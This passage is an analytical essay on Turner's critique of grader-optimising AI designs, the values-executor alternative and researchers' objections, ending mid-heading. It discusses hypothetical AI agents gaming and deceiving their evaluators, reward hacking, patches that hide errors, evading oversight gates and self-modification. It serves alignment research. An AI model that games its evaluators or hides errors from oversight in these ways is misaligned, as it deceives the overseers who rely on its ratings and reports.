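Turner criticises a design that appears in several proposals for safe AI, in which one component, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader (his word for an evaluator), rates them. His usual example is an AI that should make diamonds, a goal he chose because it avoids the complications of human values. The designers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, then train the actor to find plans with the highest possible estimates. If the training succeeds completely, the actor aims for high estimates, and it will make diamonds only while doing so is the best way to get one.

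Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimiser. In a clarification from December 2022, he added that the grader's output must be the main or only quantity the actor optimises. An agent can therefore use ratings without being a grader-optimiser. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he uses a rating to choose, but his goal is an enjoyable day. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun.

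Training on ratings doesn't make an agent a grader-optimiser. If designers reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond, the reward strengthens whatever thinking led the robot there, which might concern diamonds, shiny objects or something else. Turner argued in a companion essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that an agent trained with reward need not seek reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimiser" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, for example by taking the reward for eating pizza without eating any. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a model of the world to plan.

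The definition doesn't require tampering, because the grader doesn't have to exist. An agent could rate each plan by how highly Albert Einstein would have rated it after thinking about it for a while. The agent can't tamper with Einstein, because he is dead, but it could still look for plans that would have fooled him.

Turner tests his readers' understanding of the idea with two short stories about a man called Bill. In the first, someone has stolen Bill's diamonds, and he considers whether to call the police or spend a few more seconds thinking of other ways to get them back. In the second, Bill lies on his bed and wants only to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself better. Both Bills rate their options, but only the second fits the definition.

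Turner relies heavily on these examples because he has no exact definition of the boundary. In a discussion with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, he tried several wordings, found none of them sufficient, and said he was still somewhat confused about the distinction he wanted to draw.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's main illustration is a story about a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can choose what he will care about. She could produce what Turner calls evaluation-child, who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. Or she could produce value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well.

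Each day, evaluation-child tests his possible plans on a mental model of his mother. For each plan, the model predicts what would happen and adds a mark for hard work to a mark for good behaviour. He carries out the plan with the highest total. Value-child drops any plan he expects to involve slacking.

Value-child and evaluation-child behave alike at first, because the mother is a good judge of the plans that a young child can think up. Their behaviour diverges once evaluation-child understands her judgement well enough to find errors in it. His mother has a crush on his gym teacher, so his model of her slightly overrates plans that involve being near the gym teacher. He therefore works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. Later, he examines the model more closely and discovers that if he writes a strange series of symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted 63 degrees to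 the left, it returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He still wants a high rating, but he can now get one without doing any schoolwork. Value-child has become just as clever, but scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work, so the plan doesn't appeal to him.

Turner also describes how value-child might think, since some readers doubted that such a mind was possible. On his first day back at school, value-child's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about games during maths. He cares about learning and now expects to learn less, so he traces the problem to the conversation and looks for a way out of it. He asks one friend about a homework problem and starts walking away. He comes up with a plan that involves hard work because he wants to work hard, without searching for the plan he would rate as the most hard-working, and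 the high rating is a side effect. He has also made a decision about his future thoughts, and Turner's remedy for rating errors relies on this ability.

### Why present goals don't protect a grader-optimiser

The story shows that the remedy in the previous section is incomplete. Turner points out that evaluation-child already judges possible futures with his current evaluator, as Demski's observation-utility agent does. That evaluator is his present model of his mother, and he does not plan to alter her or the model. He still chooses the blackboard plan because the unaltered model rates it at 10 million.

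Judging patches by present goals still protects the patch-writing agent's evaluator from tampering, but it does not protect against a patch whose predicted consequences the present evaluator rates highly because of its own mistake. An agent that aims for a high rating has a reason to exploit such mistakes.

Turner thinks it is misleading to describe high ratings as a slightly inaccurate measure of the right goal. He asks readers to imagine two people obsessed with diamonds, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. Their goals differ, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He expects a superintelligent AI that cares about evaluations of diamonds to make none, because its goal concerns the evaluations rather than the diamonds. The comparison holds only if the grader has errors that a superintelligent actor could find, an assumption he defends separately.

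### The trap of searching every plan

Turner makes the same argument against any agent that rates every possible plan with a fixed function and chooses the one rated highest, a procedure known as argmax. Considering one more plan can do harm, although designers like argmax because the agent seems free to ignore any plan that isn't better. The agent can judge whether a plan is better only by its rating, which may be wrong. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Argmax compares them all, so the optimiser's curse is at its strongest, and the agent must rate even the most misleading plan correctly.

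He goes through several evaluators to show how each would fail. One is a group of people with enhanced abilities who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking, so that they stopped early and wrote down a huge number. A formula that counts diamonds in a simulated future would give high ratings to plans that the simulation gets wrong, or to arrangements of matter that the formula wrongly counts as diamonds. Even an evaluator that used a humanlike concept of a diamond would give its top rating to whatever object activated that concept most strongly, which would probably not be a diamond.

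Choosing at random among the top-rated plans wouldn't help much. Suppose an agent can get the maximum rating either by persuading the evaluator directly or by building a second AI that does the persuading. If building the AI takes 20 fewer steps, the agent can do anything in the 20 steps left over. With ten possible actions per step, about 10²⁰ times as many top-rated plans involve building the AI as persuading the evaluator directly. Turner therefore expects a random choice to pick a plan that builds the second AI, which would be dangerous in its own right. The designers also couldn't solve the problem by giving a very low rating to anything suspicious, since recognising every suspicious plan is as hard as rating every plan correctly.

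A correspondent objected that argmax would be perfectly safe with an evaluator that gives 1 to sitting in a particular chair and chewing bubble gum in an exactly specified way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and narrowed his claim to cases where the agent is supposed to find a good plan that its designers could not have specified. Self-improvement is usually such a case, because an agent that writes its own patches is useful for finding changes that nobody listed. An agent that switches between three settings its designers have tested is like the bubble-gum example.

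The number of available actions matters for similar reasons. Turner counts approval-directed agents, which take the action an overseer would rate most highly, as grader-optimisers. He thinks the problem should be mild if such an agent has few actions to choose from, but he expects a capable one to find seriously misleading options once an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English, a length that a patch can easily exceed.

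### The non-adversarial principle

Turner supports his case with a design rule from Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment. The rule is that designers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them. Doing so is a mistake even if the search finds nothing, because it at least wastes computing power. The article compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. It also considers an AI that should stay off the internet. If designers only disconnect its hardware, the AI may still be searching for a way online, and they are relying on that search to fail.

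A design that pairs an actor with a grader breaks this rule. The actor works to find plans that the grader overrates, and the grader must do extra work to avoid overrating them. The same thing happens inside a self-modifying agent if the component that writes patches learns to get them past the gate. The rule does not prove that such an agent will fail, since a strong enough gate could keep blocking bad patches. Turner argues that designers created this contest and could choose a design without it.

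Many researchers hope that improving the actor and the grader together will keep the grader ahead, since checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner replies that checking stops being easier once the actor knows how the grader works and chooses plans to deceive it. If you want only a high rating from someone who rates plans by expected diamonds, an honest plan for making diamonds may not be your best choice. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that this remains true if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal judgements, with no calculation behind them. He adds that even if somebody could train a secure grader, relying on it would be unwise, since other designs don't need one.

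### Values that steer the search

Turner calls the alternative a values-executor. It depends on shard theory, an account of values he developed with Quintin Pope, in which a value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small rules, such as to reach for candy on seeing it or to plan how to get some when hungry. Together these rules lead the person towards futures with candy.

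A value of this kind doesn't have to be correct everywhere. If someone lost the rule that makes them salivate on hearing the word "candy" when hungry, they would still like candy. But when argmax is applied to a grader, a single bad error anywhere in the space of plans can decide the outcome. Turner also denies that a person's values contain a number the person could maximise. A search for the input that makes the candy rules fire most strongly would probably turn up something other than candy, even in someone who loves it.

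In the proposal, values also steer what the agent thinks about, which is the part most relevant to self-deception. A capable agent can decide whether to spend five more minutes on a problem by predicting what those minutes would lead to. Turner applies this to a diamond-seeking agent that could either improve its methods of making diamonds or search through plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences. The agent predicts that one of the simulated minds might trick it into approving a worthless plan, which would mean fewer diamonds, so it works on its methods instead.

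The argument depends on the difference between how an agent would rate a deceptive plan and how it rates the decision to examine that plan. If the agent examined the plan in detail, it might give the plan the highest number it can represent, but it might rate the decision to examine it at −1. A grader-optimiser would treat the enormous rating as a reason to examine the plan, whereas a values-executor would see only that examining it leads to a mistake. Turner compares this to a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at one particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away because of the values he has elsewhere.

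The agent's forecast of where a line of thought will lead can also be wrong. Turner accepts this, but argues that nothing in the agent is searching hard for such mistakes. He has a point, at least while the agent is choosing among a few lines of thought, because the optimiser's curse is then mild. The curse would get worse if the agent compared thousands of lines of thought and chose the one with the best forecast, because the agent would then be searching over its own thinking in the way Turner warns against.

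### The pseudocode for a diamond-seeking agent

Turner sketched the idea as a short planning program, which he describes as preliminary and missing a great deal. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. Its world model predicts the consequences, and its diamond value scores them.
2. The world model suggests five modifications to the plan, drawing on what it has learned.
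3. For each modification, the world model predicts the consequences of the changed plan, and the diamond value scores those.
4. If the score is higher than that of the current plan, the changed plan takes its place.
5. The agent carries out the plan it has, and goes back to step 2 unless it has finished.

Self-prediction enters at step 3, where a comment in the code marks it. It matters because a plan can be an instruction to run a different kind of search, as well as a physical action. If the proposed change is to look for diamonds nearby, the world model has to predict only the surroundings and the agent's movements. If the change is to search ten million designs for a diamond-making machine and build the one that looks best, the world model also has to predict what the agent would come to believe during that search. If the model predicts that the agent would be fooled by a bad design,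 it predicts few diamonds, and the change fails at step 4.

(As Turner published it, the code sends the old plan to the world model at step 3 instead of the changed one. Read literally, it would never accept a change, but this is evidently a slip.)

The loop's only protection against self-deception is the world model's knowledge of the agent itself. Without that knowledge, the agent would approve the ten-million-design search as readily as an agent using argmax would. The loop optimises less strongly than argmax in one respect, since it considers five changes at a time and accepts any improvement, but the sketch doesn't limit the number of rounds. The next section discusses Shah's objection that the program looks like an ordinary grader-optimiser.

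Turner's answer depends partly on step 2. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning how to get different things. An agent rewarded in training for getting diamonds will tend to suggest plans about diamonds. An agent rewarded for high outputs from a diamond grader will readily suggest studying how the grader works. On this account, designers can't make an agent safe by fitting a new evaluator to an old plan generator.

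### Choosing between self-modifications

The earlier model of patches can show how this would work for an agent that is changing itself. In that model, one patch in a million is rated 100 points too high. Suppose the agent knows this from experience and has to decide how many patches to generate before an automatic routine installs the one with the highest rating.

| Patches generated | Expected rating of the installed patch | Expected true gain |
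|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 66 | 1.4 |

A grader-optimiser chooses the million because of the flaw. Without the flaw, the wider search would raise the expected rating by only 2.3 points. An agent that cares about its true gain chooses the thousand. The two agents have the same evaluator and the same information about it, and they choose differently only because their goals differ.

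The example makes the proposal look slightly better than it is, because an agent that could recognise the flaw would do better to run the wide search and throw out the suspicious patches. Limiting the search helps when the agent expects flaws that it wouldn't recognise. An agent that had never suspected the flaw would generate the million patches in good faith. If the agent is unsure whether its evaluator has the flaw, the smaller search becomes the better choice only once it is about 56% sure that it does.

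An agent that distrusts its evaluator must still use it to judge any proposed replacement. Turner quotes a suggestion from Vivek Hebbar, in which the evaluator tries to approximate some ideal standard. Such an evaluator would predict that searching widely and taking whatever it rates highest would give a poor result by that standard, but it would approve replacing itself with a more accurate evaluator. Turner likes the framework but doubts that people have an ideal standard in mind, and thinks that ordinary values can serve the same purpose. In either case, the agent has to distinguish a more accurate evaluator from one that only seems more accurate, and its present evaluator may be wrong about that too.

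Turner imagines Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raising a harder objection. If an agent keeps making itself smarter, it will in effect consider more and more options, and the optimiser's curse should return. Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, and will reject such an upgrade if it can predict the result. He accepts that this leaves the agent with its own problem of aligning its successors, but thinks it would have advantages over human designers. In a longer story about training a diamond-seeking AI, he imagines it installing tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values drift, and limiting how strongly any one value can influence it. A tripwire could undo a bad patch only if it detected the damage, so the agent would need a test for drift that the patch hadn't also corrupted.

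To make an agent value diamonds, Turner proposes rewarding it for approaching them and penalising it for approaching other objects instead, starting before it understands its training well enough to game it. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares expects the agent to end up with many values, only some of them about diamonds, and sees no reason why reflection should settle on diamonds in particular. Turner replied by pointing to later steps in his account of training, where the agent guards against drift in its values and reaches a compromise among them. But he agreed that forming the diamond value properly is hard, and named it as one of the main ways the plan could fail.

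### What Turner concedes

Turner accepts that a values-executor can make rating errors. One reader suggested that value-child might learn some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery could make him more hard-working, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that value-child could make this mistake, and that it would be a case of overrating a plan. But he argued that value-child isn't looking for such mistakes, so they should be rarer and less extreme.

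The concession matters more here than in Turner's general argument because the operation is a self-modification. Turner observes that in everyday choices people suffer from the optimiser's curse all the time and rarely die of it. If he is in a bad mood while considering a research project, he may pick a worse one and lose a month. An agent that damages its own judgement may be unable to repair it. Rarer errors are still an improvement, but a self-modifying agent needs them to be rare enough that none of its many changes does permanent harm.

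He also concedes that one part of an agent can mislead another. Someone who wants a golden laptop may tell himself that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help other people. His desire for luxury has shaped the plan to appeal to his altruism, which then becomes a reason to support it. This motivated reasoning resembles the contest between an actor and a grader, except that nobody designed it, and an agent with many values could have many such contests inside it. Turner expects them to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its values to negotiate a settlement, but he doesn't say when or how that would happen, and an agent might rewrite itself many times before then. Finally, he accepts that an outside adversary can deceive a values-executor by controlling what it observes.

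### Turner's later position

Turner has since qualified parts of the account but has not withdrawn the argument against grader-optimisers. At the end of 2022 he turned from theory to experiments. He and his colleagues studied a neural network that solves mazes and found, as they expected, that it had several goals that depended on the situation. By changing a single number inside the network, they could often send it to a different part of the maze. This supports his picture of values as situational influences. It doesn't test whether an agent would steer its own thinking away from its errors, because a maze-solver of this kind isn't known to think about its own thinking.

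In October 2024 he wrote that shard theory was broadly correct, but he wished he had called it a "frame" instead of a theory and had stated its claims as separate propositions, which would have been easier to criticise. He also thought it fit chatbots less naturally than agents. A few months later he reported a failed prediction. He had expected that adding a suitable vector to a language model's internal activity would make the model more truthful in general, by strengthening a truthful mode it already had. With newer models the method did no better than a well-written prompt, which he counted as slight evidence against shard theory.

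The *Team Shard* mentorship page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Turner as an independent researcher and invites applicants to help put shard theory on a "firmer mathematical footing". The claim that reflective agents will avoid misleading themselves currently has no supporting theorem comparable to the one for realistic agents.

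## The view that every capable agent needs a strong evaluator

Turner's critics mostly accept that evaluation-child would exploit the mistakes in his evaluator, but they doubt that an agent with values of its own avoids the problem. Rohin Shah, Steven Byrnes (who works on the safety of brain-like AI) and Wei Dai (a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy) raised this objection in discussions of Turner's essays. They think every design depends on somebody judging plans well, and that Turner's proposal mostly moves that work from the finished agent to its training.

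### The same risk in both designs

In Shah's description, which fits both designs, a capable AI carries out plans that some process has selected very strongly. Nearly every proposal for making those plans good has people supply information about what is good, which then influences the selection. If something in this process goes slightly wrong, the plans will be excellent by a slightly wrong standard and may be terrible by the right one. A grader-optimiser fails by tricking its evaluator, while a values-executor fails by having values other than the intended ones and pursuing them just as hard.

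His example is "almost-value-child". The mother wants her son to care about working hard, but he comes to value challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades fall. His mother has failed, even though he has found no flaw in anybody's judgement and isn't fooling himself. Turner's parable starts with a child who already has the right values, and both Shah and Dai asked how the mother instilled them. Turner told Dai that such minds must be possible, because some people do care about hard work. He suggested giving the child sweets and praise while he is working hard, and explaining why he is getting them.

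Turner also replied that values don't have to be exact. If some odd impulse took over his decisions whenever he saw one particular QR code, his life would probably turn out much the same. Shah agreed that a value can survive the loss of a piece, but he worried about adding a wrong one. Trainers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for diamonds. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which leads to diamonds during training and to a universe full of clear quartz later. In Turner's own account, values steer the agent's search, so the agent would use its full ability to pursue a wrong value.

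The patch-writing agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its trainers reward patches that stop error messages, and some of those patches only hide the errors. The agent might learn to value programs that produce no error messages. It would then hide errors to achieve that goal, regardless of any test results.

### What a competent evaluator could see

In Turner's examples the evaluator usually receives only the finished plan, which Shah thinks makes its job needlessly hard. If the plan is to synthesise a DNA sequence and release it in a pond, someone who sees only the sequence can't easily tell what it is for, but the agent that designed it probably knows. A values-executor has an advantage because the part that judges a plan can use the knowledge that produced it. Shah would give a separate evaluator the same advantage by showing it all the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the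 model's entire training history. Judging a system that knows more than its judge is called the informed oversight problem, and Shah doesn't claim that anyone has solved it.

For the patch-writing agent, this means a gate that checks the agent's notes and discarded drafts along with the patch. Such a gate would catch a patch that games the tests if the agent had written down that it does. It would work less well against an agent that had learned which notes get patches accepted.

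Dai proposed a more cautious evaluator. Turner had imagined enhanced people who spend 5,000 years rating a plan and fall victim to it. Dai said that in their place he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely, he would return an error instead of a rating. Turner answered that the procedure gets hacked unless it is robust to every possible input. That seems to overlook that a plan can't persuade Dai if he never reads it. But he eventually has to decide whether he is ready to read it, and he could be wrong.

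Shah applies the same thinking to self-improvement. A good evaluator would reject a plan that made the agent far more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match, but would approve plans to make the evaluator wiser or to first work out how to align a successor. Charles Foster, an AI researcher who defended Turner's position in a long exchange with Shah, pointed out that this requires the evaluator to rate some plan for strengthening itself above every plan that tricks it. Shah agreed. In the earlier model of patches, where an ordinary patch rates about 7 at best and a flawed one about 100, a sensible upgrade to the evaluator would lose to any flawed patch.

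But Shah doesn't think a values-executor can safely grow smarter either. He expects that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through lack of caution. People have values and mostly don't live for high ratings, so having values is evidently not enough to make self-editing safe. Those who stayed safe would do so by thinking ahead about which edits might change what they cared about, and by reconsidering their values as they learned more. An AI could learn these habits from people or from existing knowledge, but Shah sees no reason why a values-executor would learn them more easily than an evaluator would.

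The example is only a thought experiment, but it bears on Turner's proposal, in which a planning program avoids self-deception by predicting what would happen to the agent's own thinking. People are bad at predicting the effects of altering their own brains, and for the same reason an agent could be bad at predicting the effects of an untested rewrite of its planner.

### How accurate training has to be

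Foster compared how many things designers must get right with each kind of agent. With a grader-optimiser, they have to make the agent care about the evaluator's ratings and also need an evaluator that withstands anything the agent can think of. With a values-executor, they only have to make the agent care about diamonds. It will then use its own intelligence to avoid mistakes, because mistakes mean fewer diamonds.

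Shah called this a good heuristic but thought that both difficulties came from the deeper difficulty of evaluating a model's plans accurately. If an agent in training holds a picture of diamonds up to its camera and its trainers reward it, they are training it to pursue pictures instead of diamonds. Trainers who never make such mistakes already have the evaluator that a grader-optimiser would need. On this argument, anyone able to build a good values-executor could also build a good grader-optimiser.

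The weak step, as Shah himself pointed out, is that an 80% solution to evaluation might be enough to instil a value, while an agent that optimises against the evaluator might require better than 99%. Turner's case depends on such a gap. He argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that robust grading is unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural, and that plausible ways of training an agent without it are easy to describe. Until the agent is smart enough to steer its own training, trainers have to reward it correctly in the situations it actually meets, but they don't have to be right about every plan it could consider.

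How much this helps depends on the kind of error. The flaw that affects one patch in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in training that covers 10,000 patches, compared with 63% for an agent that searches a million patches, so Turner is right about rare errors. But if the trainers always mistake hidden bugs for fixed ones, and 1% of the agent's early patches hide bugs, they would reward the wrong thing about 100 times over 10,000 patches. The number would probably be higher, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. The difference between 80% and 99% accuracy is therefore little reassurance when the 20% of errors are all the same mistake.

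Foster would have said the deeper problem was understanding the reasons for a model's decisions. Trainers who could read those reasons could reinforce the right ones, even if the resulting plans were too complicated to check. Shah counted this as evaluating the plan accurately, and agreed that it was a leading candidate for how to do so. By the end, Foster still found values-executors more promising on balance, though he said this was not obvious.

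Turner summarised the dispute by listing how hard he thought each of them considered the various steps:

| Step | Turner | Shah, as Turner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Build an agent that aims for an evaluator's ratings | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Build an agent with a chosen value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from the ratings agent, once built | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Get good results from the values agent, once built | Hard | Hard |

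Shah and Turner disagree less in practice than they appear to in the table. Shah would oversee training with the strongest evaluator available and accept whatever motivation results, rather than build a grader-optimiser on purpose. He expects most systems in the near to medium term to pursue direct goals. Turner agrees that methods like debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, would produce systems with direct goals. But he expects researchers who keep thinking in terms of actors and graders to waste years on evaluators that no agent can exploit. Shah would study evaluation in either case, to notice when an agent has learned a subtly wrong value.

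### Whether Turner's own program is a grader-optimiser

Turner's sketch of a diamond-seeking agent surprised Shah, who thought it was exactly the sort of planner Turner had been warning against. As far as Shah could see, the agent proposed changes only to raise the score from its diamond value.

When asked what would turn the program into a grader-optimiser, Turner first said he would replace the diamond value with one directed at the diamond value's output. Shah replied that the planner would be the same in both versions, so it would search equally hard for errors in each. Turner then admitted that his answer had been incomplete, and added that the component that suggests plans would also differ after a different history of rewards. He would be surprised if the diamond agent proposed an attack on its own evaluator, but not very surprised if the grader-optimiser did.

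Shah accepted this and asked why it mattered. If the agents differ in safety because of what each was rewarded for, then any comparison has to cover how the agents were rewarded, and Turner's did not. Shah also could not find a definition that excluded Turner's program but included approval-directed agents, which Turner rejects.

Byrnes drew a cleaner distinction between two cases. In the first, which covers every planner, one part of the agent lists plans and another part grades them. He thinks people work this way, with the feeling that a plan is a good idea serving as the grade, and he considers this almost a tautology, like saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. In the second, the agent's world model also includes its own evaluator, and its goal is to make that evaluator output a high number. A hedonist, who aims to feel good about his own thoughts, fits this second case,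 but few people do. Byrnes suspected that Turner had been conflating the two.

Turner replied that he kept expecting to find a disagreement and didn't. After they talked further, he blamed his own unclear writing and added the December 2022 clarification to his definition. He still resists describing ordinary thought as a limited search for the highest-rated plan, because he expects a full search to turn up garbage.

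Byrnes continued to think that Turner's complaints apply mainly to crude evaluators. They are strongest when people write the evaluator in advance and never update it, and it judges an enormous range of strange plans only by their consequences. An evaluator that learned as the range of plans grew could mark a plan down for looking sketchy. It could also tolerate damage as well as Turner's values do. If it compared each plan with a billion remembered patterns and averaged the results, losing a few patterns would hardly matter.

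He also questioned whether values-executors avoid the contest between actor and grader. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds, and the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. When the AI acts on the difference, the programmer sees it exploiting a loophole, but by its own idea of a diamond it has found a great way to make more of them. The conflict seems to disappear in Turner's account because he describes the agent without including the programmer.

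### Searching less or judging better

Dai reasoned from his own experience of making plans. The more plans he considers, and the stranger they are, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also to mistake a really bad one for a good one and act on it. He thought he could either manage the search, by choosing how many plans to consider and where to look, or improve his judgement so that a wide search became less risky.

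The patch model shows roughly how the two remedies interact. If one patch in a million has the flaw, an agent that always installs the top-rated patch does best by examining about 50,000 patches, for an average gain of about 2.8. If a better evaluator made the flaw ten times rarer, the best number to examine would rise to about 400,000 and the average gain to about 3.2. A better evaluator therefore makes a wider search worthwhile, but searching beyond the new best number would still lower the average gain.

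Dai asked whether someone who searches this widely has become a grader-optimiser. Turner said no, because Dai would not want to be handed the plan he would rate highest of all possible plans, at least not to carry it out, whereas a grader-optimiser would want that above all else.

Dai's harder challenge was that people are already the sort of agent Turner recommends, and they are not especially safe, since they join cults and adopt crazy ideologies. Turner replied that most of this is due to adversaries who shape ideas to win converts, and that an agent that reflects on its own thinking would avoid the rest. Dai answered that many harmful religions and philosophies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. He added that an AI might have to search as much as a whole society does to match its abilities, and in less familiar territory. Turner conceded that dangerous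 thoughts might be more common than he had supposed, but maintained that this did not affect his argument against searching for the highest rating. That is true, but it does not answer Dai's question of whether the alternative is safe enough.

They also disagreed about competition. Dai expected an AI that didn't try to find the best-rated plan to lose to an otherwise equal AI that did. Turner thought the first AI would win, because the second would waste effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Another commenter asked how to keep the benefits of planning without the danger. Turner said he had no such proposal, and wrote that value-child "will kill you" if you give him bad values.

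### Better by what standard?

To improve its evaluator, an agent needs some idea of what would count as an improvement. In Hebbar's framework, the evaluator is meant to approximate an ideal utility function. Dai found this tempting but couldn't make it fit his own case, because he has no specification of his ideal values. The best-known candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. But he first read about it on a blog, so it can't be what he had been trying to approximate before then, and he might yet decide that it's a bad idea.

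Dai knows that his judgement goes wrong, because he has done things he later regretted and he sees other people taken in by propaganda. He tries to improve by looking for patterns in these mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas, doing philosophy and talking to selected people, none of which requires him to know the final standard.

Another commenter described this as comparing foresight with hindsight. An agent estimates how good a plan is before acting, and judges how good it was afterwards. The estimate can be wrong because the agent mispredicts the outcome, as when an investor underestimates the chance of losing a client's money. An agent can also predict the outcome correctly but misjudge how much it will like it, as when someone is talked into trying coffee by a friend and finds it disgusting.

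Foster suggested a related division, between the part of an evaluator that predicts outcomes and the part that scores them. Let M(p) be the outcome an agent predicts for plan p, and T(p) the outcome that actually follows. The agent scores outcomes with u, while v is the score they deserve by some other standard, such as the designers' intentions. The total error in the rating is then the sum of two parts:

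u(M(p)) − v(T(p)) = [u(M(p)) − u(T(p))] + [u(T(p)) − v(T(p))].

The first bracket is a prediction error, which the agent would recognise as a mistake. The second is the difference between the agent's standard and the designers'. Suppose the patch-writing agent values closed bug reports and expects a patch to help it close 12 more. It closes 9, and only 4 of those bugs are really fixed. By the designers' standard, the agent overestimated by 8. It can discover 3 of that 8 by checking its records, but the other 5 aren't errors by its own standard, so predicting more carefully won't reveal them.

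Hindsight helps only if the agent's later judgement is at least as good as its earlier one, and a self-modification can alter the later judgement too. If an agent that values fixed bugs installs the edit that makes it count closed reports instead, it will later approve of the edit. The agent could expose the change of goal by consulting a saved copy of its old evaluator, but the copy would have all the old evaluator's mistakes.

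Sometimes the agent's standard is unsettled. Shah imagines a diamond-making AI that finds a way to save energy by letting in some impurities. With fleets of factories, even a saving of 0.001% is large, so it spends time working out how impure a diamond can be. One could say that its drive for efficiency leads it to search for errors in its concept of a diamond, and that it has to strengthen the concept in defence. Foster thought that an agent devoted to diamonds would see the danger, and might commit itself to a purity threshold before changing anything. But if each small relaxation seems harmless, the agent has to foresee where a series of them would lead.

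### Whether Bill is deceived

In one of Turner's two stories about Bill, Bill's diamonds are stolen. If he fell for a plan that only made him feel as though he had recovered them, he would have made a mistake by his own standard.

The other Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and Shah asked what is wrong with that. The goal is coherent, and Bill can pursue it carefully. Before putting electrodes in his brain, he might worry that the person who felt rich afterwards wouldn't really be him, and study consciousness to make sure the plan wouldn't backfire. This looks much like the diamond-maker worrying about impurities.

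Turner called the second story ambiguous, since Bill might be aiming for a future belief or only for a plan that he rates as promising. If he rates the electrode plan highly and it then fails to change his beliefs, he has achieved the second aim but not the first.

| What Bill wants | Electrodes make him believe | Electrodes fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real diamonds | Goal missed | Goal missed |
| To believe he has diamonds | Goal met | Goal missed |
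| To find a plan he rates highly | Goal met | Goal met |

The Bill who wants to believe can make mistakes, and has reason to avoid them. If the electrodes work, he holds a false belief about diamonds, but his evaluator made no error in recommending the electrodes. He has deceived himself in the everyday sense but not the technical one. The Bill who wants a highly rated plan can't be wrong about the plan in any way that matters to him. Foster had this second kind of agent in mind when he said that a grader-optimiser would study its own predictions to exploit them.

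Turner's side claimed that grader-optimisation defeats an agent's own interests, so even an agent with bad goals should give it up on reflection. Shah replied that such an agent isn't working against itself, and gave the counterexample of AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions for the highest expected reward. AIXI's reward comes from outside, and it has no further standard by which the reward could be mistaken, so it would gain nothing by changing its aim. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much.

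The concession matters for self-modification because an agent that cares about outcomes has its own reason to look for flaws in its evaluator before rewriting itself. If an agent cares only about ratings, it lacks that reason, and someone else would have to look. Shah thinks someone else has to look even when the agent cares about outcomes, because they may be the wrong ones.

### Evidence that would help to decide

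The largest open disagreement is about how accurate an evaluator has to be to instil a value. Researchers could train agents with evaluators that contain known mistakes, some rare and some systematic, and then set other agents to search for plans that the same evaluators rate highly. If the trained agents mostly did the intended task while the searching agents exploited the mistakes, Turner's gap would be real. If both ended up with the same faults, Shah would be right that the problem had only moved. (The next section takes up the evidence on what trained models pursue.)

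Turner's claim about where plans come from is also testable. He predicts that an agent rewarded for results will rarely suggest studying its own evaluator, even when it knows it has one and could gain by studying it. Frequent suggestions to do so would support Shah's reading of the program. Observers would have to examine the plans the agent considered as well as those it carried out, since a good final check could reject a bad generator's plans before the agent acted on them.

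Byrnes and Turner now disagree more about which evaluators the criticism applies to than about the facts. A fair test would run the same agent, with the same range of plans, against a fixed evaluator and against one that keeps learning and can penalise suspicious plans. If Byrnes is right, the learning evaluator should hold up much better as the range of plans grows. Turner expects a capable enough agent to defeat both.

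Dai asks how often an agent with decent values misleads itself when nobody is trying to mislead it. To measure this, experimenters could keep adversaries out, widen the agent's search step by step, and compare its forecasts with results judged by a standard it cannot alter. In the self-modifying case, the agent should also know that its evaluator has a flaw, but not where the flaw is, and should be free to choose how widely to search before it changes itself. Turner predicts that an agent that cares about results would choose to search less. Shah's brain-editing example suggests that some would go ahead anyway.

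## Do trained models pursue the rating or the task?

Turner's proposal requires training to produce agents that care about results, even though trainers decide what to reinforce by rating the agent's work. Good performance doesn't show that training has done this, because a patch-writing agent that wants working code and one that wants high ratings will submit the same patches wherever the evaluator is right. Training could also produce an agent that has no aim and only follows habits that used to earn high ratings. Experiments can tell these agents apart only by creating cases where doing the task well doesn't earn the highest rating, or by changing what the agent believes about the rating.

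### How true quality rises and then falls

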